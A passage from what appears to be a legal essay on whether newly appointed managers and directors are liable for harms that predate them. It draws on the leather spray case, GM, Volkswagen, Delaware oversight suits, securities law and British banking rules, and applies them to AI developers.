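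Any one of the managers could say that his silence had made no difference, because the others would have refused a recall. For the injuries after the meeting, the court answered that the managers had jointly decided not to recall the sprays, so each was responsible for what all of them failed to do. Four injuries came before any joint decision, so for those the court reasoned that when a measure needs several people's cooperation, each person who withholds it helps to cause the failure to act. Otherwise every manager could escape liability by pointing to the equally wrongful inaction of the rest.

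A lecture handout by Kirsch (2010), in *Wirtschaftsstrafrecht*, reproduces the main exchange about this. Ingeborg Puppe called the first argument circular because people are joint offenders only if each has helped to cause the result, and the court used their joint liability to prove that each had. Werner Beulke and Gregor Bachmann replied that a joint offender must have a significant role in a common plan, but his part need not be a cause by itself. Their reply covers only intentional offences, so the four negligence findings depend on the court's second argument. That argument seems sound to me in its result, though it stretches the usual test of whether the harm would have happened anyway. Münster (2022), in *Bestrafte Innovation?*, examines both causation problems for autonomous machines.

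### Managers who join later

The judgment gives no appointment date for any defendant, so it is unclear whether any of them took office after the sprays first went on sale. That is possible, because the company had sold the same products for a long time before the complaints began. But the court found that all four had put dangerous sprays on the market as managing directors, and it did not treat any of them as a newcomer.

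The question of new managers arose from an objection by Bernd Schünemann, a criminal law scholar who rejected a criminal duty to recall in cases like this. He argued that a manufacturer is responsible for goods because it controls them, and that it loses this control when it hands them over. He added that basing the duty on earlier conduct leads to absurd results. A new manager who had done nothing wrong would have no duty to recall the product, while a pensioner who had sold it years ago still would.

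The BGH answered that someone who joins a business normally takes on the predecessor's duty along with the tasks. A person who leaves still has a duty, but only to do what an outsider can, which might be little more than passing on a warning. On control, the court thought it enough that a recall was possible in practice. The manufacturer receives the injury reports, and dealers are more likely to act on its recall than on a stranger's warning.

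This is the clearest judicial statement on inherited harm in the cases so far, but it is one sentence, the court cited no authority for it, and the convictions did not depend on it. It also bases a newcomer's duty to act on her having accepted the job, whereas the original managers had to act because they created the danger. That is close to Chief Justice Bird's reasoning in the Californian condominium case, and it is easier to defend than the idea that one person can inherit another's wrongdoing.

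Other theories give different answers. If the duty comes from the manufacturer's obligation to monitor its products, as the Mainz court thought, it applies to a newcomer too, because monitoring is part of the job she takes on. On Schünemann's theory, she is responsible for cans in the warehouse but not for those in the shops. Even his theory could support a duty to withdraw a dangerous AI model that the developer hosts itself. In the continuing debate, Mittelberg's *Die Ingerenz* (2025) bases the duty on a general principle that people must remove the consequences of their wrongful conduct. A newcomer has no such conduct of her own, so her duty would need a separate explanation.

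Suppose a fifth managing director had joined the parent company on 1 June 1981. She would not be liable for injuries before that date. She could be liable for injuries from cans the company made or distributed afterwards, even if she inherited no duty, because the court treated production and sales as the managing directors' own acts. Whether she inherited a duty to recall matters only for cans already with dealers, but such cans caused 28 of the 38 injuries after the meeting.

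She would also have some time to act. The prosecution must prove, with a probability bordering on certainty, that the step she failed to take would have prevented the injury. She would have had to call a meeting and win the vote, and the recall would have had to reach the dealers in time for them to take the cans off sale. The BGH accepted that the time needed to call the meeting counts, so an injury on 3 June would almost certainly fall outside her responsibility. She must also have been at least negligent, so a newcomer whose colleagues hid the reports from her has a defence that she would not have under the strict reading of Park.

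A new director would risk liability by endorsing the old decision. The heads of the subsidiaries may not have attended the May meeting, but they became joint offenders by approving its outcome before the later injuries occurred. A newcomer who read the minutes in June and agreed with them could become a party to the decision in the same way. The same would apply to a carmaker's new chief executive who confirmed a predecessor's refusal to recall cars.

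For some wrongs, holding the post is not enough to make a director liable. In *Unlauterer Wettbewerb einer GmbH* (2014), a civil case about unfair competition, the court held that a managing director is personally liable for the company's breaches only if he took an active part in them or had a duty under general tort principles to prevent them.

A manager who argues for a recall and loses the vote has a defence if she did everything possible and reasonable. None of the leather spray defendants had even proposed a recall, so the BGH did not say how much that requires. The Mainz court had expected each manager to act alone if the others refused, even if it ended his career. The BGH held that no manager could order a recall on his own authority, but it did not decide whether a dissenter must then alert the supervisory board or the health authorities.

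## General Motors and Volkswagen: chief executives who took office after the defect arose

Mary Barra became chief executive of General Motors (GM) on 15 January 2014, nearly twelve years after one of its engineers approved a dangerous ignition switch. Herbert Diess joined Volkswagen on 1 July 2015, about nine years after its staff began developing software that cheated emissions tests. Both scandals became public within three months of those dates. American prosecutors charged GM but none of its employees. German prosecutors charged Diess for allegedly withholding information from investors after he joined, not for designing the software.

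### A switch that was too easy to turn

GM's ignition switch took so little force to turn that a driver's knee could knock the key out of the "run" position while the car was moving. The engine then cut out, the driver lost power steering and power brakes, and the front airbags might not open in a crash. GM admitted this in a statement of facts attached to the *Verified Complaint* (2015) of the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York.

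GM's specification required a torque, or turning force, of at least 15 newton centimetres, but early switches fell short in the supplier's tests in 2001 and 2002. The engineer in charge wrote that he was "tired of the switch from hell" and told the supplier to carry on. GM fitted the switch first to the Saturn Ion, which went on sale in 2002, and then to the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other small cars.

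Drivers soon complained that their engines were cutting out. Engineers considered repairs in 2004 and 2005 but decided that stalling was not a safety problem. They rejected a change to the key that would have cost less than a dollar a car. They do not seem to have realised that the switch also disabled the airbags. An Ion driver whose airbags failed to open had already died in July 2004.

In April 2006 the engineer who had approved the switch ordered a stronger one for new cars but kept the old part number, so nobody could tell the two apart without dismantling them. When colleagues asked him in 2012 why only the older cars were affected, he denied making any relevant change. Even so, by that spring some of GM's staff knew the switch had a deadly defect.

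Federal rules required GM to report a safety defect within five working days, but GM took about 20 months. Some of the people involved wanted spare parts and a complete explanation ready before they told the regulator. In June 2013 a 23-year-old man died in Quebec when his Cobalt hit trees and the airbag did not open. That December the committee of three vice-presidents that decided on recalls asked for more study. The committee voted for a recall on 31 January 2014, and GM announced it on 7 February.

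### What Barra knew

Barra had been chief executive for 16 days when the committee voted, but she had previously been GM's executive vice-president for product development, purchasing and the supply chain, according to Insurance Journal (2014). She and other senior executives told Congress under oath that they had not known how serious the problem was until 31 January.

GM hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the recall had taken so long. In *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas* (2014), he told a Senate subcommittee that his team had interviewed more than 230 witnesses and found "a lack of accountability, a lack of urgency" throughout the decade. His report described how the problem passed through "an astonishing number of committees" without any identifiable decision-maker. GM dismissed 15 employees, including a vice-president for regulatory affairs and a senior product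 liability lawyer, according to *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report* (2014), a notice from NAFUSA, an association of former federal prosecutors.

Accounts of what Valukas found about Barra differ slightly. General Motors announced that she learned of the safety problem only after the recall decision, while MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014) put the date in December 2013. Both may be partly right. Jalopnik's *GM's Scathing Internal Inquiry Is A Tale Of Bureaucratic Incompetence* reports that Barra heard in December that GM was reviewing data for a possible recall, but learned of the defect itself on 31 January. The December news could matter under a test like California's, which covers hazards that a director should have known about. A lawyer for an injured driver would ask whether a careful head of product development would have followed it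 up.

The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, told Valukas that his report amounted to a corporate defence against criminal charges. Valukas also helped represent GM in its settlement with prosecutors, so the main evidence that Barra did not know comes from an inquiry by GM's own counsel. The statement of facts is consistent with his finding. It traces knowledge of the defect up to supervisors and lawyers, including GM's safety director, and does not mention Barra. But GM agreed to that statement as part of the settlement, so it is not fully independent either.

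An executive promoted from within has more than one appointment date. If car safety law had an offence like the one in Park, based on authority to correct a violation, prosecutors could ask what Barra had the power to do as head of product development. That she became chief executive two weeks before the recall would then be a much weaker defence.

Barra's decisions as chief executive matter most after 31 January. The first recall covered the Cobalt and two Pontiac models but left out the Ion, which had the same switch. Some staff thought the Ion's different electronics made it less risky, while others attributed the omission to a mistake in the crash data. GM added the Ion and three other models on 25 February, after intense criticism in the press. An Ion driver hurt between those dates would have been injured after she took office, and a court could reasonably have asked what she had done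 to check which cars had the switch. GM then extended the recall to cars that might have received the faulty switch during repairs, which brought the total to 2,190,934 vehicles in the United States, according to the regulator, NHTSA (2014).

### Why no GM employee faced charges

GM settled with federal prosecutors in September 2015. *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against General Motors* sets out the terms. GM forfeited $900 million and accepted an independent monitor, and prosecutors agreed to drop two charges after three years if it complied. One charge was for concealing the defect from the regulator. The other was for defrauding consumers, partly because dealers had sold about 800 used cars with the faulty switch and a GM safety certificate.

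Both charges covered only the period from the spring of 2012. Today's GM is a different legal entity from the one that designed the switch, because it took over the business in a bankruptcy sale in July 2009. In the settlement it refused to accept responsibility for what the old company had done or known, much as a new executive might refuse responsibility for events before their appointment.

GM acknowledged 15 deaths, counting only crashes in which the switch may have stopped the front airbags from opening. That definition seems to leave out a woman in Georgia whose family's lawyers blamed the loss of power steering. GM settled her case for $5 million. GM's compensation fund for victims counted 124 deaths and 275 serious injuries, according to IndustryWeek's *GM Reaches Settlement After Criminal Ignition Probe* (2015).

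The agreement did not protect individuals from prosecution, but prosecutors were not going to charge any, according to JURIST's *GM reaches $900 million settlement of criminal charges over faulty ignition switches* (2015). Congress had not made it a crime to report a car defect late, so prosecutors needed to prove some other offence, such as fraud. "We apply the laws as we find them," the chief prosecutor, Preet Bharara, told reporters, according to Courthouse News. The duty to report also fell on GM and not on its employees. Even the safety director had no authority to tell the regulator about a defect until the three vice-presidents had decided there was one.

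Barra's recent appointment therefore does little to explain why she was not charged, since people who had known about the defect for nearly two years were not charged either. Park faced much stricter American law, because Congress had created a crime that covered food executives but no equivalent crime for reporting car defects late.

GM later put its safety work under one vice-president, Jeff Boyer. He would be easier to hold responsible for a delay than a chain of committees would be, but he also inherited a defect that other people had created and hidden.

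### Diess's first month at Volkswagen

Volkswagen's software detected when a diesel car was undergoing an emissions test and cut its nitrogen oxide emissions, which were much higher on the road. About eleven million vehicles had the type of engine involved. In its *Annual Report 2025*, Volkswagen dates the software to 2006 and maintains that nobody on the group's board of management knew about it until the summer of 2015.

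Earlier warnings included a May 2014 memo about an outside study of the cars' emissions, which staff prepared for the group's chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, and put in his weekend post. Volkswagen later admitted it had no record of whether he took any notice of it, according to The Truth About Cars (2016).

Diess came from BMW to run the core VW brand, while Winterkorn still ran the whole group. On 27 July, 26 days after he started, Diess attended a meeting at which the diesel problem came up. *Documents Show Volkswagen CEO Diess Knew About Illegal Devices* (The Truth About Cars, 2018) cites a Der Spiegel report for this. Volkswagen said in 2016 that the discussion took place "on the periphery" of a regular meeting about product problems and that it had not yet reconstructed the details. According to Autocar, documents from the meeting allegedly show that Diess, Winterkorn and the finance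 chief, Hans Dieter Pötsch, discussed when to tell the US authorities.

Volkswagen admitted the cheating to American regulators on 3 September. The regulators made it public on 18 September, which the company had not expected, and its shares lost up to 37 per cent of their value within a week. Winterkorn resigned a few days after the announcement.

### A charge about silence

Prosecutors in Braunschweig charged all three men with market manipulation in September 2019, when Diess was the group's chief executive and Pötsch chaired its supervisory board. German law requires listed companies to tell investors promptly about matters that could affect the share price. The prosecutors argued that Winterkorn had known about the problem and the potential damage since at least May 2015, Pötsch since 29 June and Diess since 27 July, according to the Associated Press' *Volkswagen bosses Herbert Diess,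 Hans Dieter Poetsch and Martin Winterkorn charged*. They said each man should have ordered a notice to the markets at that point. The alleged motive was to protect the share price, according to MLex's *Key VW execs charged with market manipulation in Germany* (2019).

The accusation against Diess thus concerned roughly eight weeks in the summer of 2015. It did not depend on who wrote the software, and he could not have answered it merely by pointing out that the software existed before he took the job.

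Volkswagen responded that its managers did not yet have enough concrete information to be obliged to inform the market. They had relied on advice from the law firm Kirkland & Ellis that US regulators would follow their usual practice and agree a settlement before any announcement. That defence would have been equally available to a long-serving manager. Diess's side added that he had joined only in July and could not have foreseen the effect on the markets. This seems reasonable, because the offence depended on the financial consequences as well as the cheating, and a newcomer might hear of illegal software without knowing what it would cost. His argument would have been weaker if the prosecutors could show that someone gave him an estimate on 27 July.

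No court ruled on the allegations against Diess and Pötsch. In May 2020 the Braunschweig court ended the proceedings in return for €4.5 million each. Volkswagen paid for both men on the grounds that neither had broken the law or breached his duties to the company, according to Reuters. German law allows a case to end this way without a trial or an admission of wrongdoing, according to Deccan Herald. The case took up several months of Diess's time as chief executive.

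Former Volkswagen chief executive Martin Winterkorn agreed in 2021 to pay the company €11.2 million over his role in the diesel scandal. In September 2025 Germany's highest civil court sent the dispute over shareholders' approval of the settlement back to a lower court because Volkswagen had not let shareholders ask about his assets, according to Bloomberg Law's *VW Loses Top Court Case Over Diesel Deal With Ex-CEO* (2025).

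### Managers prosecuted for the deception itself

Several managers with longer histories at the group faced fraud charges over the deception of car buyers. In April 2019 prosecutors charged Winterkorn and four others, according to DW's *Ex-VW boss Martin Winterkorn charged in Dieselgate scandal* (2019). The first big Braunschweig trial ended in May 2025 with four convictions, and Deutsche Wirtschafts Nachrichten's *Urteile im VW-Skandal* lists the sentences by role. AWP's *Dritter Prozess im VW-Dieselskandal mit fünf Angeklagten* covers the separate case against Rupert Stadler, who ran Volkswagen's subsidiary Audi. The latest trial began more than eleven years after the scandal broke, according to dpa-AFX's *Noch ein VW-Dieselprozess*.

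| Defendant | Accusation | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Herbert Diess | Informing investors too late | Closed in 2020 for €4.5 million, paid by Volkswagen |
| Martin Winterkorn | Fraud | Trial halted since July 2025 because of his health |
| Former head of diesel engine development | Fraud | Four and a half years in prison; appeal pending |
| Former manager for powertrain electronics | Fraud | Two years and seven months in prison; appeal pending |
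| Former board member for development | Fraud | 15 months, suspended; appeal pending |
| Rupert Stadler | Fraud | 21 months, suspended, and a €1.1 million payment; final since December 2025 |
| Six former managers and employees | Failing to stop production and sales despite knowing of the software | On trial |

The heaviest sentences in the first Braunschweig trial went to managers close to the engineering, while the former board member received a suspended term. Those convicted see themselves as scapegoats. The defendants accused one another and repeatedly pointed to Winterkorn, who denies criminal responsibility and has not had a full trial.

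Prosecutors say the six people now on trial knew about the illegal software and, in breach of duty, did not stop Volkswagen making and selling the cars. The charge does not require each of them to have designed the software, much as the leather spray managers could be guilty of failing to recall cans already in the shops. A new head of a car brand who learned that its engines were illegal and let sales continue might face the same charge. The 2019 case against Diess did not include that accusation. Two defence lawyers have called for acquittals, and the court has yet to hear the evidence.

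### How quickly a new chief executive has to act

On the German prosecutors' theory, a new executive's time to act starts when he learns of the problem, and he gets no extra time for being new. They gave Diess the latest of the three dates because he allegedly found out last. His appointment mattered only because it limited how early he could have known. A new chief executive's first briefing on an old problem may therefore be the most important event of his early months, and it would be sensible to keep a record of what people say there.

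A newcomer can also ask the right question and accept a bad answer. In July 2012, a newly hired GM lawyer asked colleagues why the company had not recalled the Cobalt. They replied that engineers were still working on a solution, and the lawyer concluded that the legal department had done all it could. GM did not recall the car for another 18 months. A junior lawyer had little power to demand a better answer, but a chief executive who accepted the same reply would have a much weaker excuse.

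Barra and Diess are hard to compare. Barra was an insider at General Motors, which had to report to a safety regulator, while Diess came from outside to lead Volkswagen, which also had to inform investors. They worked under different laws, and the American rule on late reporting had no criminal penalty. These two cases don't show whether being new helped either of them, or whether Barra would have faced charges under German law. The duty to inform investors would also be of little use against the head of a privately owned company, even if its product were very dangerous.

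Neither case produced a judgment on how long a new chief executive may take to act on a defect. Both companies also disclosed the problem within weeks of the dates on which Barra and Diess allegedly or admittedly learned of it, so the cases don't show what would happen to a new chief executive who stayed silent for a year. The two scandals are famous partly because they were so large, and a new chief executive who found a smaller defect and quietly fixed it would probably leave no court record. The Braunschweig trial may clarify when managers who did not create a defect must stop sales, but the court has set hearing dates up to December 2028.

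## Delaware oversight suits: Boeing and directors who joined later

Shareholders also sued General Motors' directors over the ignition switch. The Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's specialist business court, dismissed the case in 2015. GM had a system for reporting risks to its board, but nobody had used it to tell the directors about the switch. The shareholders argued that the system should have been better, but Vice Chancellor Glasscock held that a poor system was not evidence of bad faith. Delaware's Supreme Court upheld his decision in 2016.

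In 2021 the same court let a similar suit proceed against the directors of Boeing, whose 737 MAX airliner had crashed twice. The main difference was that, according to the complaint, Boeing's board had never tried to monitor safety.

### What the duty of oversight requires

Lawyers usually call these suits Caremark claims, after *In re Caremark International* (1996). Caremark was a healthcare company that pleaded guilty to fraud over payments to doctors who referred patients to it. The case cost the company about $250 million. Chancellor Allen approved a settlement in which the directors paid nothing, because he thought the case against them was weak. But he wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure they learn whether the company is obeying the law.

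Delaware's Supreme Court adopted this idea in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), a case about a bank that paid $50 million after its staff failed to report suspicious transactions. Directors breach the duty if they utterly fail to set up a reporting system. They also breach it if they have a system but consciously fail to monitor it, which in practice usually means ignoring a warning, or "red flag". Either way, shareholders must show that the directors knew they were not doing their job. The bank's directors won because they had a working system and no sign that it was failing.

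The oversight test is much harder for claimants to meet than negligence. The directors in the Californian condominium case could be liable for a danger they should have known about, whereas a Delaware director who carelessly overlooks the same danger has not breached the duty of oversight. An oversight claim seeks to recover the company's own losses, such as fines, lost sales and compensation paid to victims, so any damages go to the company. Shareholders gain only through the value of their shares.

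*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) showed that an oversight claim could survive a motion to dismiss. Listeria in ice cream made by Blue Bell Creameries had killed three people, and the company had to recall all its products. The board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss food safety and no rule requiring managers to pass on bad test results. Managers had received such results, but the board's minutes did not mention them. Blue Bell replied that it followed food regulations and that managers kept the board informed about operations. The Delaware Supreme Court thought this was not enough, because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream, so the board itself had to try to monitor it.

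Petrin (2026), in *AI Accountability from the Outside In*, reports that no court has yet applied the oversight duty to AI. He thinks the Marchand line of cases could make claims easier where AI is central to a company's business. At a developer that sells little besides its models, their safety would probably count as central. Petrin also sees a difficulty for claimants, since directors can hardly ignore a danger that nobody could foresee. But he argues that successful lawsuits over a harm should put managers on notice of it, citing a jury verdict against Meta and YouTube over addictive design. Because lawsuits are public, a new director can read about them before her first board meeting.

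Officers also owe a duty of oversight. In *In re McDonald's Corporation* (January 2023), Vice Chancellor Laster let a claim proceed that David Fairhurst, the company's global head of human resources, had ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment. Laster reasoned that a chief executive's duty covers the whole company, while most other officers are responsible mainly for their own areas. Within those areas, they must try to gather information and report red flags to their superiors or the board. Officers, like directors, are liable for oversight failures only if they acted in bad faith.

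A safety officer's area would include the risks of models that the developer released before she joined. If she finds an alarming test report and sends it to the chief executive and the board, she has probably done most of what this duty requires, even if they then do nothing. She cannot defend keeping the report to herself on the ground that the model was released before she joined.

### Boeing before and between the crashes

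On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia and killed 189 people. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. On both flights, software that Boeing had added to the aircraft pushed the nose down after a faulty reading from a single sensor.

Vice Chancellor Zurn ruled on the shareholders' suit in September 2021. At that stage she had to assume the facts in the complaint were true, but the shareholders had based many of them on Boeing's own board papers.

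Those papers showed little sign that the board monitored safety before the first crash. None of its committees was responsible for the safety of the aircraft. The audit committee dealt with risk in general, mostly financial risk. The directors did not discuss safety regularly, and managers had no instructions to bring safety problems to them. Managers occasionally sent the directors updates, often about production and schedules, but Zurn did not accept these as a system for monitoring safety. Employees' warnings reached managers but not the board.

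The board was also slow to respond to the Lion Air crash. The directors first held a call about it on 23 November, more than three weeks later, and attendance was optional. The chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, assured them that the aircraft was safe, and they treated the crash largely as a publicity problem. In February 2019 they decided to put off an internal investigation until the official ones had finished. They set up a committee on aircraft safety only after the second crash, which happened that March.

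Zurn allowed the oversight claim against the directors to proceed on both grounds, that they had no system for monitoring safety and that they ignored the first crash. She thought the complaint supported an inference that they knew they were failing in their duties, partly because the lead independent director had publicly described a more active response than the board's records showed. She dismissed a separate claim about the decision to let Muilenburg retire with some of his unvested pay.

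In *Boeing*, Weinstein, Epstein and colleagues (2021) place the ruling in a series of Delaware decisions that exposed independent directors to possible personal liability after product safety disasters. Boeing's directors settled for $237.5 million without admitting wrongdoing, so no court decided whether they had breached their duty. Their insurers paid the money to Boeing, which also agreed to add a director with safety experience and appoint an ombudsman for employees' concerns. The settlement gave nothing to the families of the dead, who had separate claims against Boeing.

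### Directors who joined later

Zurn assessed the board largely as a group and did not distinguish members by when they had joined. She had little need to, because most of the directors in office when the shareholders sued had served through both crashes. Nikki Haley, the former US ambassador to the United Nations, joined in April 2019, after both crashes, and could not have prevented either as a director.

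A director who joined between the crashes, say on 1 January 2019, is a harder case. She could not be responsible for the board's failure to monitor safety before October 2018. The board she joined had no safety committee, but two months of leaving that unchanged would be weak evidence that she knew she was neglecting her duty, especially if she had asked for a committee. The claim that the board ignored a warning would be a greater risk to her. She would have known about the Lion Air crash, and in February she would have had to decide with the other directors whether to delay the investigation. If she voted for the delay after reading the same papers as they did, her recent arrival would do little to distinguish her from them.

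The hotel group Marriott bought its rival Starwood in September 2016 without knowing that hackers had been inside Starwood's reservation database since 2014. Marriott found the intrusion, which affected up to 500 million guests, in September 2018. In *Firemen's Retirement System of St. Louis v. Sorenson* (2021), Vice Chancellor Will dismissed the shareholders' suit. The claims over Marriott's checks before the purchase came too late. For the period afterwards, she considered what the directors had known and done while they were responsible for the database, and found no sign of bad faith. They had received reports about weaknesses in Starwood's security, and managers had told them that fixes were under way.

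The Marriott ruling concerns a board that took over a company, but the same reasoning should protect a director who joins a board and inherits a hidden danger. It would protect her less if nobody was fixing the problem or if she stopped asking about it.

Delaware's rule on time limits also fits inherited harm quite well. Shareholders of AmerisourceBergen, a drug distributor, sued its directors and officers over its role in the opioid crisis. The defendants argued that the suit came too late because the alleged failures had begun many years earlier. Laster held in *Lebanon County Employees' Retirement Fund v. Collis* (2022) that when a failure to act continues, shareholders can still sue over the part that falls within the time limit. He did not decide when a new director becomes liable. But if a board's inaction can be a new wrong each day, a director who joins partway through and knowingly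 continues it commits her own wrong but does not take on her predecessors'.

Resigning at the first sign of trouble does not always protect a director. The chairman of Puda Coal, a mining company, had secretly transferred its main asset to himself. Its independent directors found out and resigned, leaving him in control. In 2013 Chancellor Strine refused to dismiss the claims against them and suggested that leaving could itself be a breach of duty. A director of an AI developer who quits in protest over safety, without first trying to make the company act, might face the same criticism. But Strine was ruling orally on unusual facts, and most resignations would be much easier to defend.

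### How new directors can end a suit against old ones

New directors can also affect whether shareholders may sue on the company's behalf, regardless of those directors' own conduct. The board normally decides whether the company sues. Shareholders can sue on its behalf only if they ask the board to sue and it wrongly refuses, or if asking would be futile because too many directors could not judge the claim fairly.

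Delaware's Supreme Court set out the current test for futility in a 2021 case about Facebook. The judge looks at each director in office when the shareholders sue. A director does not count as impartial if she gained a material personal benefit from the alleged wrong, faces a substantial likelihood of liability for it, or depends on someone who gained such a benefit or faces such liability. Shareholders can go ahead without asking the board if at least half of the directors are not impartial.

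A director who joined after the wrong usually doesn't face a substantial likelihood of liability for it, so each new appointment makes a suit harder to bring. On a board of ten where everyone served through a disaster, shareholders need to show that five directors face that likelihood. If independent directors have since replaced six of the ten, only four could face it, and the suit will probably end before a court examines what the old board did. The new directors can still have the company sue their predecessors, but boards seldom do.

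Shareholders who sue quickly have some protection, because under *Braddock v. Zimmerman* (2006) a later change of directors does not defeat a claim that was already validly before the court. But if a judge dismisses the complaint and the shareholders file an amended one, they may have to satisfy the test against the new board.

A derivative claim against an officer may fail even after a court has found it legally sound, as happened in the McDonald's case. In March 2023 Laster dismissed the claims against the directors because they had responded to the harassment once they knew about it. The board could therefore judge the claim against Fairhurst impartially, so Laster dismissed that claim too. The safety officer of an AI developer could escape a derivative suit in the same way if the company's board were impartial.

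This arrangement is reasonable when new directors actually investigate. It also gives a company in trouble an incentive to replace its board before shareholders sue. It doesn't stop prosecutors or injured people from bringing cases, because they don't need the board's permission.

### Charter limits and the 2025 amendments

Delaware lets a company's charter, its founding document, protect directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty, bad faith or knowingly breaking the law. Oversight claims require bad faith, so the protection does not block a valid one, but shareholders cannot win damages by proving only that a director read her board papers carelessly. A new director who takes too long to understand an old model's risks is therefore fairly safe from damages in a derivative suit if she is honestly trying.

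Officers have less protection than directors. Since 2022 a charter has been able to protect some of them, including the chief executive and the heads of finance and law, but only against claims that shareholders bring for their own losses, not against claims by the company or derivative suits. A safety officer may not be covered unless she is among the company's highest-paid executives or has agreed to be treated as a covered officer. A charter provision also cannot excuse conduct from before it took effect, so a developer that adds one after an accident cannot use it to protect officers for the decisions that led to the accident.

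In March 2025 Delaware amended its company law after several large companies had left the state or threatened to. The changes made it harder for shareholders to collect evidence but did not alter the duty of oversight. Shareholders who ask to inspect a company's records before suing now generally get formal documents, such as board minutes and papers given to directors. To see more, they must show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the specific records are essential.

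Board minutes may be enough to show that a board never discussed safety, as at Boeing and Blue Bell. But an officer's emails are often the only proof that she knew of a danger and kept it from the board. The amendments make those emails harder to get, so they might protect a safety officer who did not report a danger more than a board that neglected safety.

They also strengthened the presumption that a listed company's directors are impartial if they meet the stock exchange's independence rules. The legislature wrote this mainly for transactions involving conflicts of interest. It is less clear how much the presumption helps a director who may herself be liable for poor oversight.

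### Share offerings: the date of filing decides

Unlike the oversight cases, Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 ties a director's liability to a date. Before a company sells shares to the public in the United States, it files a registration statement describing its business and risks. If the statement contains a material falsehood or leaves out something needed to make it accurate, people who bought the shares can sue everyone who was a director when the company filed the relevant part. They can also sue the people who signed the statement, including the chief executive and finance chief, and anyone who agreed to be named in it as a future director.

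Buyers don't have to prove that a director knew about the falsehood. To avoid liability, the director has to prove that she investigated reasonably and had good reason to believe the statement was true when it took effect. For sections that an expert such as an auditor has certified, she only has to show that she had no reasonable ground to doubt them. A director who resigns before the statement takes effect can avoid liability if she also tells the company and the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in writing that she will not be responsible for it.

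In *Escott v. BarChris Construction Corporation* (1968), Judge McLean held a new director liable for errors in a registration statement, other than those in the audited accounts. He wrote that section 11 of the Securities Act applies to a director "no matter how new he is". BarChris, which built bowling alleys, filed the statement in March 1961. Auslander, a banker, joined the board on 17 April, and the company filed amendments before the statement took effect on 16 May, 29 days after he joined. He had asked about the company before joining and accepted general assurances from its managers, but he did not check the statement's contents.

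A director who joins the day after the final filing of a registration statement is not liable for it under section 11, even if she soon discovers that it is false. She could still break other laws by repeating the falsehood.

Anthropic's recent share offering illustrates the sequence of dates. The company is incorporated in Delaware, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on 26 October 2026. Anthropic (2026) explained that day that nobody could buy the shares until the statement took effect. It filed an amended version on 2 November and priced the shares at $83 on 18 November, and trading began the next day, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

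Anyone who was a director on 26 October can be sued under section 11 over what Anthropic filed that day. Someone who joined between then and 2 November would, like Auslander, be answerable at least for the parts filed while she was on the board. As an invented example, suppose the filing left out a serious safety failure in an existing model. A director who left in December could still be liable under section 11, but one who joined that month would not be. Buyers must sue within a year of when they discovered the problem or should have, and no later than three years after the offering, so the former director's exposure would end by late 2029.

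The amounts at stake could be very large, since the offering raised $81.3 billion. But section 11 measures losses from no higher than the offering price, so someone who paid $111.50 on the first day could recover nothing for a fall to $90. Buyers must also show that their shares came from the registered offering, as the U.S. Supreme Court confirmed in *Slack Technologies v. Pirani* (2023). Anthropic let employees other than the founders sell up to 10 per cent of their holdings from the first day, so people who bought on the stock exchange may struggle to prove where their shares came from. Investors who bought directly in the offering would find this much easier.

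Anthropic's IPO filing contains about 94 pages of risks. Anthropic told investors that its models might act in "unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways" and that its insurance might not be sufficient, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. These warnings reduce the risk of a section 11 claim, although a warning that something may happen can mislead investors if it has already happened.

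A company's public warnings that its models may take harmful actions could make an oversight claim easier, because its directors can hardly say later that model safety was a side issue. A director who joins next year can read the warnings before she accepts. She would do well to ask which board committee deals with them, perhaps one like the independent committee in the White House accord, and what that committee has done.

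Anthropic's structure could also affect who gets to sue. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, elects four of the seven directors and can generally remove them. After a disaster, the trust could replace all four before shareholders sued. Only three directors from the time of the disaster would remain, and shareholders would need four, so they would have to show that at least one of the new directors was not independent. If they sued before the trust replaced anyone, all seven directors would count toward the four.

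Delaware generally requires shareholders who bring a derivative suit to have owned shares at the time of the wrong. Someone who bought shares on 19 November 2026 could not sue over a failure of oversight that had ended by the summer, but could sue over one that the board knowingly allowed to continue.

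## Laws that state the date: British bank managers and Indian drug companies

Section 11 ties a director's liability to the day a company files a document. British banking law and Indian drug law instead tie it to the period when a person was in charge. Under the British rule, a new manager can be liable for letting an old breach continue. The Indian rule covers whoever was running the company when it committed the offence.

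Britain introduced the Senior Managers and Certification Regime in 2016 in response to the financial crisis. Two regulators enforce it. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how financial firms behave, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, oversees the soundness of banks and insurers. People normally need a regulator's approval before they take a senior post covered by the regime.

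### Four conditions

Section 66A of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, headed *Misconduct* (2020), lets the FCA penalise a senior manager who did too little to prevent or end a breach by the firm. Four things must be true of the same period:

1. The person was a senior manager of the firm.
2. The firm broke a regulatory requirement, or an earlier breach continued.
3. The person was responsible for managing an activity that the breach concerned.
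4. The person did not take the steps that a manager in that position could reasonably have taken to stop the breach occurring or continuing.

The manager need not have known about the breach, and no customer has to have lost money.

Suppose a bank's software for spotting suspicious payments fails in January, a new manager takes over that area in June, and the bank repairs the software in December. The breach is still going on when she arrives, so the first three conditions are met on her first day. Whether the FCA can penalise her depends on what she does next. She is not liable for January to May, before she took the post. Without the words about continuing breaches, she could have argued that the breach occurred in January and that she was not responsible for it.

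If the bank had instead sent customers a single misleading letter in March, there might be no breach left for her to end in June. Whether a breach continues depends on the requirement the firm broke, not on section 66A. FCA rules require firms to "establish and maintain" suitable systems and controls, so a bank whose systems stay inadequate is probably in breach every day. A missed deadline for a report, as in the earlier Californian example, may be different, and copying the British wording would not make clear whether that breach continues.

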